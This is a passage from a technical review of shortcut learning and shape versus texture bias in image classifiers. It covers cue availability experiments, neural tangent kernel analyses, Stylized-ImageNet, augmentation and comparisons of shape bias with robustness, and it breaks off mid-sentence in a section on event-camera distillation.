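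Each example has a label $y$, either $-1$ or $+1$, and two hidden numbers. One, $z_s$, is the potential *shortcut* cue, which is more available and usually less predictive. The other, $z_c$, is the *core* cue. Given the label, each number comes from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and its center at $y\mu_i$, so its sign is a guess at the label. The predictivity of cue $i$ is

$$\rho_i = \Pr(y = \text{sign}(z_i)) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{erf}\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right)$$

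where erf is the error function, which gives areas under a bell curve. A center at 1.28 makes the cue right 90% of the time, and a center at 1.04 makes it right 85% of the time.

The network receives the hidden numbers only as part of a list $x$ of 100 numbers:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random unit vectors, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are the *amplifications*. Doubling $\alpha_s$ doubles the shortcut's contribution to the input but leaves its predictivity unchanged. Hermann and colleagues also varied *nesting*, the number of layers of a random nonlinear network that a cue passes through before it reaches the input. More layers make the cue harder to recover.

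Even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut, since it carries some information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the statistically optimal classifier, which they find by linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two bell-shaped clouds of data points with a straight boundary. In the main experiments, the shortcut is right 85% of the time and the core cue 90%, with a correlation of 0.6 between them within each class. The optimal classifier then gives the core cue about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. Amplifying a cue reduces its optimal weight in proportion, so the optimal classifier's decisions stay the same.

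To measure a network's use of the shortcut, they tested it on $n = 900$ inputs spread evenly over a grid of values of $z_s$ and $z_c$. The reliance of a classifier is

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is its decision on input $i$. With the decisions coded as 1 and 0, a classifier that uses only the shortcut scores $+1$ and one that uses only the core cue scores $-1$. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier. A positive value means that the network uses the shortcut more than the statistics justify.

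The standard network was fully connected, with eight layers of 128 units. When both cues were right 90% of the time, it relied more on the more amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the network relied more on it even though the core cue was more predictive. In one such case, the shortcut bias was 0.53. The pattern also held when the correlation between the cues was 0.4 or 0.8.

When the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core cue and was right 85% of the time, the bias increased with the network's depth. The bias also depended on the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input. Networks with linear activations were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer was enough to produce a bias if it used ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, or tanh, which squeezes values into the range from $-1$ to $1$. In a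 separate test with equal amplifications, networks relied more on the less nested cue, as one would expect from the XOR experiment.

An amplification ratio of 64 is extreme, and its equivalent in a photograph is unclear. The vector experiments therefore support the claim that availability can outweigh predictivity better than the claim that it often does in practice.

### Larger objects and bird backgrounds

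Hermann and colleagues then put the same two hidden numbers into images. Each image was 224 pixels square and contained a circle and a square at random, non-overlapping positions. $z_s$ set the color of the circle, and $z_c$ set the color of the square. The researchers varied availability by making the circle one to five times its base size of 400 pixels.

When both cues predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, a ResNet-18's bias toward the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large, the network was biased toward it even if it was the less predictive cue. A general bias toward circles could not explain the first result, because the object's shape never changed. Max Wolff and Stuart Wolff found something similar in 2022: when an image contained two objects with different labels, networks tended to classify it by the larger one.

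Size could also matter in the cue-conflict images, where the texture often covers the whole picture. In a 2022 study that Hermann and colleagues discuss, Alexa Tartaglini and coworkers gradually faded the background texture in such images, and pretrained networks increasingly classified by shape. This fits the weaker texture bias on Geirhos and colleagues' stencil images.

For more natural images, Hermann and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto photographs of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird was a 99% reliable cue in the training images, and the researchers varied the reliability of the background. ResNet-18s trained with more predictive backgrounds were more accurate on test images in which bird and background agreed, and much less accurate on those in which they disagreed. An optimal classifier's accuracy would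 have changed far less, because the bird was a nearly perfect cue. The researchers found the same pattern in photographs of celebrities, where the network had to predict whether annotators had labeled a face "attractive", with smiling as the other cue.

Hermann and colleagues infer from this excess sensitivity that the background is more available than the bird. The inference is somewhat circular, since availability here means whatever predictivity fails to explain. The networks also learned without pretraining from about 1,200 images, which may be too few to learn what distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds.

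The researchers therefore also changed the background's availability directly. They enlarged the bird, removed up to eight of nine tiles of background, turned the background gray, blurred away its fine detail, or covered it with noise. They trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change. Networks classified the conflicting images by the bird more often when the bird was larger or when the background had lost tiles, color or detail. The results were similar for a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only a new output layer trained on the task.

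These manipulations are much better evidence than the excess sensitivity because they changed the background's appearance but not how well it predicted the label. They do not separate the two cues completely, though. For instance, turning the background gray left the bird as the only colored object, which may also have made it easier to pick out.

### Why ReLU networks favor the amplified cue

Hermann and colleagues also use the *neural tangent kernel* to explain mathematically why linear and ReLU networks differ. This function, $k(x, x')$, measures how much a training step on one input, $x'$, changes the network's output on another input, $x$. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little during training that the kernel hardly changes. The architecture and the training data then determine what the network will learn, which can be calculated with a simpler method called kernel regression.

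The theory covers wide networks with one hidden layer. With linear units, the kernel is just the dot product $\langle x, x'\rangle$. With ReLU units, it is

$$k(x, x') = \|x\|\,\|x'\|\,h(u), \qquad h(u) = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(u(\pi - \arccos u) + \sqrt{1 - u^2}\right)$$

where $u$ is the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $x'$. This is awkward to work with, so the researchers replace $h(u)$ with the quadratic $\frac{815}{3072}(1+u)^2$, which has a similar curve.

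The next step is to find the kernel's *eigenfunctions*, the patterns of output over the data that the kernel multiplies by a constant without otherwise changing them. These are the building blocks of what the network can learn. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the amplifications of the two cues, and let $A\mu = (a_1\mu_1, a_2\mu_2)$ be the center of the positive class after amplification. The researchers assume that both classes are so tightly packed that each is practically a single point, at $A\mu$ and $-A\mu$. The linear kernel then has one eigenfunction that matters, which depends on $\langle A\mu, x\rangle$. The ReLU kernel has two, with equal eigenvalues:

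$$\phi_1(x) = \frac{\|x\|}{\|A\mu\|}\cdot\frac{1 + \cos^2\theta}{2}, \qquad \phi_2(x) = \frac{\|x\|}{\|A\mu\|}\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $A\mu$.

Training combines the eigenfunctions into the network's output, each with a weight that depends on $A\mu$. Hermann and colleagues then ask how the output would change if cue $i$ were multiplied by a factor $b_i$ close to 1. A linear network has only one eigenfunction, so changing its weight multiplies every output by the same positive number and changes no decisions. The network is therefore equally insensitive to both amplifications. In a ReLU network, the two weights change by different amounts, so the mixture changes too. The researchers measure how closely the old and new outputs align, and define the sensitivity $\zeta_i$ as a derivative of this alignment with respect to $b_i$. They use the lowest-order derivative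 at which the two cues differ, which turns out to be the ninth:

$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| = \frac{5670}{\|A\mu\|^{18}}(a_1a_2\mu_1\mu_2)^8\left(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2\right)$$

The order is so high because the alignment depends only on the angle through which the rescaling turns $A\mu$, and for small angles it falls with the eighth power of that angle. To first order, rescaling either cue by the same small factor turns $A\mu$ through the same angle, and the two angles differ only in the next term.

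Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. For example, suppose the core cue is right 90% of the time, with $\mu_2 = 1.28$ and $a_2 = 1$, and the shortcut is right 85% of the time, with $\mu_1 = 1.04$. If the shortcut's amplification is 2, the bracket is $4.30 - 1.64 = 2.66$, so the network relies more on the shortcut. If the amplification is 1.1, the bracket is $1.30 - 1.64 = -0.34$, so the network relies more on the core cue even though the shortcut is slightly more available. The network is equally sensitive to both cues when the amplification is about 1.24. A shortcut that is right only 60% of the time, with $\mu_1 = 0.25$, would need an amplification of about 5 to match the core cue. When two cues are equally predictive, the network always relies more on the more available one.

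The rule gives the direction of the preference but not its size, and the difference between the cues must be tiny near the starting point because it appears only in the ninth derivative. The assumption of tightly packed classes is a bigger problem. If each class is nearly a point, either cue alone separates the classes perfectly, whatever the values of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The link between a larger $\mu$ and higher predictivity is borrowed from the formula for classes with a variance of 1. In the theorem's formula, $a$ and $\mu$ appear only as a product, so the theorem does not distinguish a reliable cue from a strongly amplified one.

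Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by fitting the kernel to 50 training samples with nonzero spread. The preference went in the direction the theory predicted with both the exact ReLU kernel and the quadratic. However, the standard deviation was 0.01, so the classes were still very tight.

### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dispute this assumption and use the same kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), to study data with more spread. They start from the fact that a wide network learns the kernel's eigenfunctions at different speeds. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is the training time. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, then when 1%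 of the error remains along the eigenfunction with the larger eigenvalue, 63% still remains along the other.

Lim and colleagues then ask which eigenfunctions have the largest eigenvalues when a shortcut holds for most of the training images. They represent the images as clusters. In Waterbirds, for example, the large clusters are waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and the small ones are the birds on the wrong background. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the images and has its center at $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. For a linear network, and for centers at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue that belongs to cluster $k$ is

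$$\lambda_k = \sum_i \pi_i\sigma_i^2 + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2$$

The network therefore learns the direction of a large cluster faster than that of a small one whose center is equally far from the origin. The shortcut holds in the large clusters, so the network learns the shortcut first.

The advantage can outlast training. After a linear network has converged under squared error, the size of its weight on the direction of cluster $k$ is

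$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\sum_i \pi_i\sigma_i^2 + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

Suppose the shortcut holds in 95% of the images, so the two large clusters each have a share of 0.475 and the two small ones 0.025 each, and every center has length 1. If the variance is 1, the weights are 0.32 for a large cluster and 0.02 for a small one. If the variance is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.71, and if it is zero, they are equal. The objection to Hermann and colleagues is therefore that assuming tiny clusters removes the effect of how common each kind of image is. When Lim and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on four clusters in two dimensions, the boundary between the classes likewise moved with the clusters' shares only when the clusters were wide.

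The two accounts seem to disagree about linear networks, which are unbiased in one and prone to shortcuts in the other. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define bias. Among linear rules, the weights in the formula above give the lowest squared error on the skewed training data. Hermann and colleagues subtract what the optimal classifier does, so a linear network with these weights would have little or no shortcut bias by their measure. Lim and colleagues count all of the shortcut's influence, including the part that the training data justify. A network can misclassify a waterbird in a forest because the training data justify using the background, or because it relies on the background more than they justify.

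Lim and colleagues also argue against the earlier explanation that shortcut learning comes from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy keeps falling as a network grows more confident, even after the network has classified every training image correctly, so training pushes the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. A known remedy, SD, adds a penalty on the size of the network's output. Lim and colleagues prove that, as the penalty grows, a linear network's boundary approaches the one it would learn from squared error, which still favors the shortcut. The pressure to widen this distance, the margin, can therefore contribute to shortcut learning but cannot be its only cause.

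To test the idea on trained networks, they define the availability of any labeling of the images. Let $K$ be the table of kernel values for every pair of images, calculated from the actual network, and let $g$ be a list of labels, each $+1$ or $-1$. Then

$$A(K, g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F}$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the overall size of the table. The score is high when images with the same label have large kernel values with each other and images with different labels do not, because a training step on one image then helps with the others in its class.

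Lim and colleagues compared the true labels with a "shortcut label" in four datasets. In Colored-MNIST, a digit's color matches its class 95% of the time, and in Patched-MNIST, a small patch in the corner is equally reliable. The other two datasets were Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task was to recognize blond hair and most blond people are women. The table gives the availability of the shortcut label minus that of the true label after 1,000 training steps, over five runs.

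| Loss | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored-MNIST | Patched-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.015 ± 0.045 | 0.020 ± 0.016 | 0.098 ± 0.013 | 0.016 ± 0.006 |
| Squared error | 0.018 ± 0.008 | 0.026 ± 0.009 | 0.083 ± 0.004 | 0.012 ± 0.005 |
| Cross-entropy with SD | 0.018 ± 0.006 | 0.016 ± 0.006 | 0.073 ± 0.022 | 0.014 ± 0.004 |

The average is positive in every case, but the gaps are small except for Colored-MNIST. The Waterbirds gap under cross-entropy is only a third of its margin of error. On Patched-MNIST, the availability of the shortcut label rose as the patch grew from one pixel to 7 by 7 pixels, which agrees with the effect of circle size in Hermann and colleagues' images.

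The results for Waterbirds and CelebA are weaker evidence than they appear, because Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels after training, based on how the network classified each group of test images. In Waterbirds, the network recognized 93% of the waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land, so the shortcut label became "waterbird on water" against everything else. A label based on the network's own predictions will naturally match them, and this one mixes the background with the bird. The measurements show that the labeling the network ended up with was well aligned with its kernel during training, but they don't forecast which cue it would adopt.

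### Forecasting the cue before training

Forecasting which cue a network will learn requires a measure of ease that can be taken before training and correctly predicts the result. Decodability in untrained networks predicted the learned cue when the cues were equally predictive, as in Trifeature. The XOR experiment shows that decodability is not enough when one cue is more predictive than another, because a network can learn a cue that no decoder could read before training if the easy cue is unreliable enough.

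A related weakness of the kernel measure is that it does not separate ease from reliability. When Lim and colleagues made a shortcut agree with the true label more often, its availability rose too. In their theory, a shortcut has a large eigenvalue because many images share it, which also makes it predictive.

Lim and colleagues also report a case in which availability pointed to the wrong cue. They shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 without pretraining. The network's test answers were closer to the background than to the true label, yet the background consistently had lower availability than the true label. They found that the network had begun by calling every image a landbird, which was right for 78% of the training images. This first shortcut resembled the true label more than the background, so it raised the true label's availability. The network later came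 to rely on the background, which was right 95% of the time. They conclude that availability can miss a shortcut that the network learns after another one.

Availability also depends on what the network has already learned. Lim and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from cats on the same photographs, in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. One network started from random weights, and the other had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats. In the network trained from random weights, the shortcut label, based on fur color, was more available than the true label both early and late in training, and the network relied on it. In the pretrained network, the true label was more available throughout training, and the network relied mainly on the animal rather than its color.

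## How training images and augmentation change the preferred cue

Pretraining on ImageNet changed which cue the dog and cat network relied on, and training images can also shift the preference between shape and texture. Researchers have raised ResNet-50's shape bias from about 20% to 62% by altering ordinary photographs, and to 81% by repainting them, without changing its architecture. Most of these gains came with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs.

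### Networks can learn shape

Convolutional networks may be biased toward texture because they have trouble learning shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested this in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflict, with shape as the label for some networks and texture for others. If texture took far fewer images or much less training time to learn than shape, the architecture or the learning process would be a likely source of the bias.

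They used three sets of images, each with a different kind of texture. The training images included 716 style-transfer images from Geirhos and colleagues, 2,875 Navon figures (large letters built from small ones), and 80,750 images from ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise, fog and motion blur. For ImageNet-C, the 19 corruption types counted as textures and 19 ImageNet classes as shapes. The researchers repeated the training with different shares of each set, from 5% to 100%.

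Both networks learned to classify by shape. On the Navon figures, they learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and less training time to do so. The Navon figures give the fairest comparison of the three image sets because the best possible score is the same for both tasks. In the other two sets, nobody knows how much of each cue the images preserve, so a difference in accuracy could come from the images.

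Hermann, Chen and Kornblith conclude that texture bias comes from training on ImageNet and not from the networks' inductive bias. Their experiment supports only part of this conclusion. The labels always followed one cue while the other varied independently, so the networks had to learn the labeled cue. This shows that the networks can learn shape, but it does not show which cue they would pick if both predicted the label. In the experiments where both did, the choice depended on how the researchers had drawn the texture.

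### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which texture does not help predict the label. An algorithm repainted each picture once in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. One lemur might have the brushwork and colors of a seascape, and the next those of a portrait. Each lemur mostly keeps its outline, but its surface appearance comes from a painting unrelated to its class.

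The algorithm is AdaIN, short for adaptive instance normalization, which repaints a picture in a single pass. A network first turns the photograph and the painting into activations. Let $x$ be one filter's responses across the photograph, with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and let $y$ be the same filter's responses across the painting. AdaIN computes

$$\hat{x} = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

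and a second network turns the adjusted activations back into a picture. Suppose a filter's responses have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the photograph, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 on the painting. A position with a response of 3, one standard deviation above the photograph's mean, then gets a response of 8, one standard deviation above the painting's. The filter still responds most strongly in the same places, which preserves the layout, but the strength and spread of its responses now match the painting.

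The conflict images were made with the algorithm of Gatys and colleagues, which is slower than the one used for Stylized-ImageNet. A network trained on Stylized-ImageNet therefore cannot get a high shape bias just by adapting to the quirks of one style-transfer method.

Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets, which process only small patches, on the new images to check that texture no longer predicted the class. The table shows top-5 accuracy in percent.

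| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

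With 9-pixel patches, the BagNet's top-5 accuracy was 70.0% on ImageNet but 10.0% on the stylized images. Geirhos and colleagues infer that Stylized-ImageNet removes local texture and forces a network to combine information over long distances. The results support the first claim better than the second. With 33-pixel patches, about a seventh of the image's width, the BagNet reached 48.9% on the stylized images, compared with 0.5% for five random guesses among 1,000 classes. Small pieces of contour evidently survive stylization, and a network can use them to classify many images correctly.

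A ResNet-50 trained on photographs nearly failed on stylized images, but one trained on stylized images did well on photographs without being tuned for them. This makes sense if the first network relies on surface texture, which stylizing destroys, and the second relies on contours, which photographs also contain.

On the conflict images, training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. AlexNet and VGG-16 also shifted toward shape. The ResNet-50 started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so it did not learn this preference from scratch.

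Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested how much of a network has to change to shift its preferred cue. They trained a ResNet-18 on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and froze its filters. Then they used stylized images to retrain only two numbers per filter in the normalization layers, one that multiplies the filter's responses and one added to them.

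This small change raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 on the 400 conflict images whose shape was in one of the 20 classes. Texture answers fell from 39 to 13 on the 100 images whose texture was also in one of the classes. A network trained on stylized images from the start named 144 of the 400 shapes, so rescaling the existing filters achieved most of the shift. Rescaling changes how much a filter counts but not the pattern it detects, so the photo-trained network must already have had features useful for shape and given them little weight. This agrees with the decoder results of Hermann, Chen and Kornblith.

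Mummadi and colleagues also shifted the preference toward shape without repainted pictures. Their method, style randomization, applies the AdaIN formula inside the network during training, with random numbers in place of the painting's mean and standard deviation. It raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 86 out of 400 for a network trained on photographs.

### Cropping

Standard ImageNet training makes shape less useful than it could be. Each time the software loads a picture, it cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the picture's area and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. If every area in that range is equally likely, 46% of the crops contain less than half of the picture. A crop from a photograph of an elephant may show only a leg or part of the flank, but its label is still "elephant". Most crops of the animal contain some skin, but few contain the whole outline.

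Hermann, Chen and Kornblith compared random crops with a fixed crop from the center of each picture. The table gives percentages.

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, center crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, center crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2 | 37.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| VGG-16 | 11.2 | 15.8 | 71.8 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 28.4 | 76.6 | 70.7 |
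| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1 | 27.9 | 80.3 | 77.3 |

Center crops raised the shape bias of all four networks. The shape match also rose in every case, from 11.7% to 16.3% for ResNet-50, so the higher bias did not come only from fewer texture answers. In a further test, texture bias fell as the minimum area of the random crops increased, which supports the explanation that random crops favor texture because they miss object outlines.

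Cropping is only part of the cause, since all four networks still preferred texture. Center crops also lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 points. This is probably because random crops give the network a new version of each picture every time, which makes the training set harder to memorize.

### Color distortion, blur and noise

Most photographs in ImageNet are well lit and sharp, so fine surface detail is nearly always available. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith altered the images to make this detail less reliable, but did not use style transfer. They applied one change at a time to a random half of the training images and kept the random crops.

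Gaussian noise, which adds random variation to the pixels, raised ResNet-50's shape bias the most, from 19.5% to 30.7%. Color distortion raised it to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Rotating images by 90, 180 or 270 degrees left it almost unchanged at 19.4%, and cutout, which blanks out part of the image, raised it only to 21.4%. The three augmentations that raised shape bias most all alter an object's surface and leave its outline roughly where it was.

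They then combined the changes. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it, and all figures are percentages. "Sketches" are drawings of the ImageNet classes.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, sketches | Accuracy, Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
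| + color distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 | 9.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 | 11.1 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 | 12.6 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| + changes to 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 | 15.1 |
| + 270 epochs instead of 90 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 | 14.9 |

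(The three bias figures for color distortion with blur are identical to those for noise alone, so one set may be a copying error.)

The last network was shape-biased, although it was trained only on photographs with fairly natural alterations. The share of its answers that matched the shape more than tripled and the share that matched the texture halved, while the share that matched neither barely changed. So it had switched many of its answers from texture to shape, unlike the network trained with Sobel filtering.

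Color distortion and blur raised the shape bias by 11 points without lowering ImageNet accuracy. The remaining 31 points came with a loss of almost 6 points of accuracy, and the largest single drop came from the larger crops. Most of the gain in accuracy on sketches came from the first two changes. Sketch accuracy stopped rising at the larger crops, although the shape bias then rose by another 13.5 points. A higher shape bias therefore did not always make the network better at recognizing images that have only shape.

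Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that the networks trained on stylized images lost a comparable amount of accuracy in gaining their shape bias. Changing two training settings, the learning rate and weight decay, produced a similar trade-off, so some of the link between shape bias and accuracy arises even when the training images stay the same.

### Is a shape-biased network a better classifier?

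In a 2018 study whose full title includes the claim that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", Geirhos and colleagues compared four ways of training a ResNet-50. The detection score, out of 100, measures how well a system built on the network finds objects and draws boxes around them in PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs. The corruption error is measured on ImageNet-C and given as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better.

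| Training images | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet and then fine-tuning on ImageNet gave slightly better accuracy than ordinary training and much better object detection. Training on both without fine-tuning reduced errors on 13 of the 15 types of corruption, none of which had been in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues attribute these gains to greater reliance on shape, which stays fairly stable when noise, rain or snow disturbs the texture. They add that bounding boxes follow objects' outlines, so a network that represents shape should place them better.

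The second row is a problem for this explanation. The network trained only on stylized images had a shape bias of 81%, but it was 16 points less accurate on ImageNet, no better at detection and slightly worse on ImageNet-C. All the gains came from networks that had also trained on photographs. The ImageNet accuracy gain was only 0.6 points, and the network that achieved it had trained for 105 additional epochs. The comparison included no ordinary ResNet-50 with the same additional training, so the extra epochs might explain a gain this small.

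In another test, Geirhos and colleagues distorted images by varying amounts. The network trained only on stylized images outperformed the ordinary network on nearly every distortion, including noise and low contrast, and approached people's accuracy. The exception was blurring. On ImageNet-C too, its error was lower than the ordinary network's for Gaussian noise (71.2 against 79.8) but much higher for out-of-focus blur (88.8 against 74.7). The researchers suggest that because paintings contain a lot of fine detail, the network may have come to depend on sharp edges.

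### Separating shape bias from stylization

Stylization makes texture useless as a cue and also makes the training images much more varied. Either change could explain why it helps with corrupted images. To separate these effects, Mummadi and colleagues made training images that emphasize shape without adding variety. They used a neural edge detector to turn photographs into white-on-black edge drawings, which removes all texture.

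The networks compared here are ResNet-18s trained on different mixtures of photographs, edge drawings and painting styles. All but the photograph-only network had a second training stage that included ordinary photographs. Every network classified about 87% of clean photographs correctly, so general accuracy does not explain their differences on corrupted images. The table gives their answers on the 100 conflict images whose shape and texture were both among the 20 classes. Shape bias is calculated from the counts of shape and texture answers.

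| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6 |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8 |
| Edge drawings, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6 |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge drawings | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0 |

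The network trained on edge drawings named the shape four times as often as the one trained on photographs, but it was slightly less accurate on corrupted images. The blend was the most accurate on corrupted images, with only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that shape bias is mostly a byproduct of stylization, and that accuracy on corrupted images improves when the training images vary a lot in appearance but still resemble photographs. Repainting photographs in the style of other photographs worked nearly as well as using paintings, which supports this conclusion. All four networks trained with some kind of style transfer did better on corrupted images than the two trained without it.

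Their claim that the network trained on edge drawings is more shape-biased than the one trained on stylized photographs is less secure. They base it on the edge-trained network giving more shape answers. By the usual ratio, that network scores 75% and the other scores 94%, because training on stylized photographs almost eliminated texture answers. In a second test, which supports their claim, they cut pictures into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled the pieces, and the edge-trained network lost more accuracy. But shuffling adds false edges, which may be especially harmful to a network trained on edges.

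The main conclusion holds under either measure, because the network trained on edge drawings was far more shape-biased than the one trained on photographs and no more robust. The conflict test had only 100 images and the main experiments only 20 classes, but the researchers report extending the findings to 200 classes and to larger networks, including ResNet-50. The results are good evidence that a preference for shape does not by itself protect a network from noise and blur. They cover only corruptions of this kind, so a shape bias might still help with other changes to the images.

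### Shape bias across 48 networks

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they had been trained on ImageNet. The methods included augmentation, stylization, adversarial training, contrastive learning and improved versions of the standard recipe. They ran every test themselves on one computer system with the same preprocessing, because published scores often come from slightly different procedures.

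They grouped the tests into four kinds:

- ordinary ImageNet photographs, including a newer test set and one with corrected labels;
- corrupted and unusually difficult photographs;
- the same classes in another form, such as cartoons, sketches and stylized pictures;
- adversarial attacks, which use the same kind of tiny changes as adversarial training.

Shape bias was consistently related only to accuracy on ordinary photographs. The more shape-biased a network was, the less accurate it was, without significant outliers. One plausible reason is that ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar outlines, which are easier to distinguish by their coats, so a network that stops using texture loses information that helps predict the label.

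The other results depended on the type of training. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on cartoons, sketches and stylized pictures, which is unsurprising because these lack the textures of photographs. Shape bias was not significantly related to accuracy on the corrupted and difficult photographs or under attack.

Among the adversarially trained networks, performance first rose with shape bias and then fell. In one series of networks trained against increasingly large changes to the pictures, accuracy under attack rose from 18.9% to 64.4%, then fell to 53.6% for the network trained against the largest changes. Accuracy on sketches rose from 23.5% to 25.3%, then fell to 17.2%. The adversarially trained networks that did best on sketches and under attack had a shape bias of about 50%.

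Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that shape bias alone cannot explain how well a network generalizes to new images. Their evidence is correlational, and they acknowledge that the adversarially trained networks were very similar to one another, so the rise and fall may be specific to that training method. The networks they tested were trained only on ImageNet, and they leave open whether a strongly shape-biased network could reach high ImageNet accuracy without additional data.

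Comparisons between architectures give the opposite result. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained 16 architectures with the same settings and found that the more accurate ones were more shape-biased, with a correlation of 0.66. Using the conflict images, Kim and colleagues found that more shape-biased networks were less accurate when only the training method varied, but more accurate when only the architecture varied.

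Kim and colleagues attribute this contradiction to the conflict images and the ratio. On REFINED-BIAS, their test with separate images for shape and texture, more accurate networks had a higher shape preference in both comparisons. Accuracy also rose with sensitivity to each cue, considered separately. Mixing pairs of images or masking regions, for example, made networks more sensitive to both cues. They argue that a good network uses both cues well, and that the ratio doesn't show this.

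The account is plausible, but the contradiction could arise even if every measurement was correct. A better architecture may extract more information of every kind, and shape has more room to improve in a network that already recognizes texture well, so the ratio could rise with accuracy across architectures. A training method that disrupts texture can raise the ratio by making the network less accurate, so across training methods the ratio could fall as accuracy rises.

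The correlation between accuracy and both sensitivities is also weaker evidence than it seems. The test uses ImageNet labels, so a network that is good at ImageNet will tend to recognize classes such as strawberries and hourglasses. The correlation would probably appear even if using both cues did not improve accuracy.

### Learning from event cameras

In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a network on photographs with the help of another network that had learned from event-camera recordings. Each pixel of an event camera records only changes in brightness, so a uniform, still surface produces no signal, while an edge moving across the sensor produces a strong one. Moving textures also produce a signal, but less reliably than outlines.

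The researchers used *distillation*, in which a student network learns to imitate the predictions of a teacher network. The teacher, a ResNet-34, had trained on event recordings of the ImageNet pictures, made by showing them on a monitor. The student, also a ResNet-34, received the original photographs. Its training minimized

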